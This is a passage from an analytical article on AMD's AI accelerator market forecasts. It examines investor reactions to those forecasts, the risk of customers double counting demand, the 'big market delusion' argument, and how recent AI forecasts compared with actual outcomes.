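Talking to more customers doesn't improve a forecast much if they all make the same assumption. A cloud company that plans to rent chips to an AI developer is relying on that developer's forecast of its own users. If that forecast is too high, both companies' plans are too high. AMD could also forecast too low, since it may know little about the plans of Chinese buyers or of companies that design their own chips. Sales have exceeded AMD's earlier forecasts, so double counting can't have been a serious problem for 2025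 or 2026.

### How investors reacted

AMD's shares fell more than 3% during the June 2023 event where it presented its first forecast, and Bloomberg wrote that the presentation had "failed to dazzle investors". The shares had already risen 99% that year, so the price probably reflected a lot of expected AI growth before the event.

Reports of how AMD's shares reacted to the $1 trillion forecast in November 2025 differ by time of day. In two versions of the same news story, Khaleej Times' *AMD expects data center market to grow to $1 trillion by 2030* (2025) reported the shares up 0.5% that afternoon, and Business Day reported them down 1.8%. According to Reuters, they closed down 2.7% and then rose 4% in late trading.

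| Date | Market forecast | AMD's shares | Other AMD news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | Down more than 3% during the event | New GPUs and server CPUs |
| October 6, 2025 | None | Up 23.7% | Supply deal with OpenAI |
| November 11, 2025 | More than $1 trillion in 2030 | Down 2.7%, then up 4% after hours | Targets for AMD's own revenue and profit |
| September 2026, Citi conference | $2 trillion in 2030 | Up more than 6% | About $70 billion of data center revenue expected in 2027 |

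By far the largest rise came on a day when AMD issued no market forecast. Rajput and Ansari (2025), in *Analysts lift AMD’s long-term revenue forecasts after OpenAI deal*, reported that analysts raised their estimates of AMD's sales in response to the OpenAI agreement. Investors can learn much more about AMD's profits from a named customer with a delivery schedule than from the size of a market the company shares with Nvidia.

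The 6% rise in AMD's share price in September 2026 is not evidence that investors believed the $2 trillion figure, because AMD also told them that its data center business could roughly double within a year, which alone could explain the gain. Share prices also move with the whole market, and Krugman warned against reading too much into such moves in *The Chips Are Down*, a talk about a sharp fall in technology shares. To isolate the effect of a market forecast, AMD would have to publish one on a quiet trading day with no other news, which it has little reason to do.

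### When every rival expects to win

Even an accurate market forecast can mislead investors. *The Big Market Delusion*, by the finance scholars Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran (2020), argues that a big market attracts overconfident founders and investors. Each company overestimates its own prospects, so the companies' combined value is too high. Prices eventually fall when investors realize that the market "is not big enough to accommodate all their growth dreams" (excerpt in Hedge Fund Alpha), though a few of the companies do succeed.

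Their evidence is three case studies: online retail in the 1990s, online advertising and cannabis. They considered the process complete only in online retail and just beginning in cannabis. Three examples chosen to illustrate an argument can show how the process works, but not how often big markets lead to it. Damodaran has since applied the idea to AI, writing in his slides that it is in "the hype phase", when companies promise more than they can deliver. He doesn't think this makes the technology worthless, and told Fortune (2024) that "every bubble leaves change that's long term."

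The argument is about companies' shares of a market, so it doesn't directly show that a forecast of the whole market is too high, but one way to apply it is to add up the sellers' expected sales. Nvidia's outlook implies about $535 billion of compute revenue in 2027. AMD's targets imply $34 billion to $39 billion of accelerator sales, or a little over $40 billion according to SentiSense. The total is about 30% more than the entire accelerator market on AMD's forecast path for that year, before counting custom chips. Either the sellers are too optimistic about their own sales or AMD's market forecast for 2027 is too low, but the total doesn't show which.

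AMD's customers could still inflate the whole chip market if they overestimate their own market shares. Suppose four AI developers each expect to win 40% of users and order enough chips to serve them. Together they will buy 60% more capacity than users need. These orders would be real sales, so the accelerator market would meet or beat its forecast for as long as the developers kept building. Sales would fall once the developers found that they had too much capacity and stopped ordering. AMD bases its forecasts on these customers' plans, so they would contain the same mistake.

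In late 2026 suppliers still couldn't meet demand, so there was little sign of unused capacity. But buyers facing a shortage order earlier and in larger quantities than they otherwise would, so a shortage is weaker evidence of lasting need than it looks.

### What a boom can and can't test

Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

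AI companies' revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies were at $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But revenue can beat a forecast even when the technology advances more slowly than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the expected pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

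This is a good reason not to dismiss AMD's figures simply because an executive gave them. But Todd scored forecasts made months ahead, mostly of what AI could do, while AMD's newest forecast is for a whole industry's sales more than four years away. A delay that is small over six months could also have a much larger effect over that period, since falling even one year behind would cut 2030 sales by about $450 billion.

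In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last or fade, so he often guessed halfway between. The fast trend continued, and his guesses were too low. In a boom, forecasters who extend the fastest recent trend score best. Without any information from customers, someone who assumed growth of about 70% a year from $45 billion in 2023 would have matched AMD's most accurate early forecast.

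AMD's several forecasts are less of a track record than they seem, because all the results so far come from the same boom. Suppose someone in 2023 thought it equally likely that growth would last until 2030 or that buyers would cut back sharply in 2028. Strong sales from 2024 to 2026 would be expected in either case. If they were equally likely in both, then by Bayes' rule those three years leave the odds unchanged. If developers are building too much, very strong sales in 2026 might even make the cutback slightly more likely.

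The record is better evidence about the near future than about later years. It shows that customers' plans for the following year or two were real, and that people who expected an early collapse were wrong. Evidence about the end of the boom would have to come from measures that would differ before 2028 depending on which view is right, such as how much of the new capacity customers use and whether AI revenue keeps up with the cost of the chips.

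AMD's frequent revisions make it harder to judge how far its forecasts can be trusted. By Su's account, the company changes its view of the market every few months as customers change their plans, and customers raise their plans when business is good. If that continues, AMD's forecast will peak shortly before growth slows.
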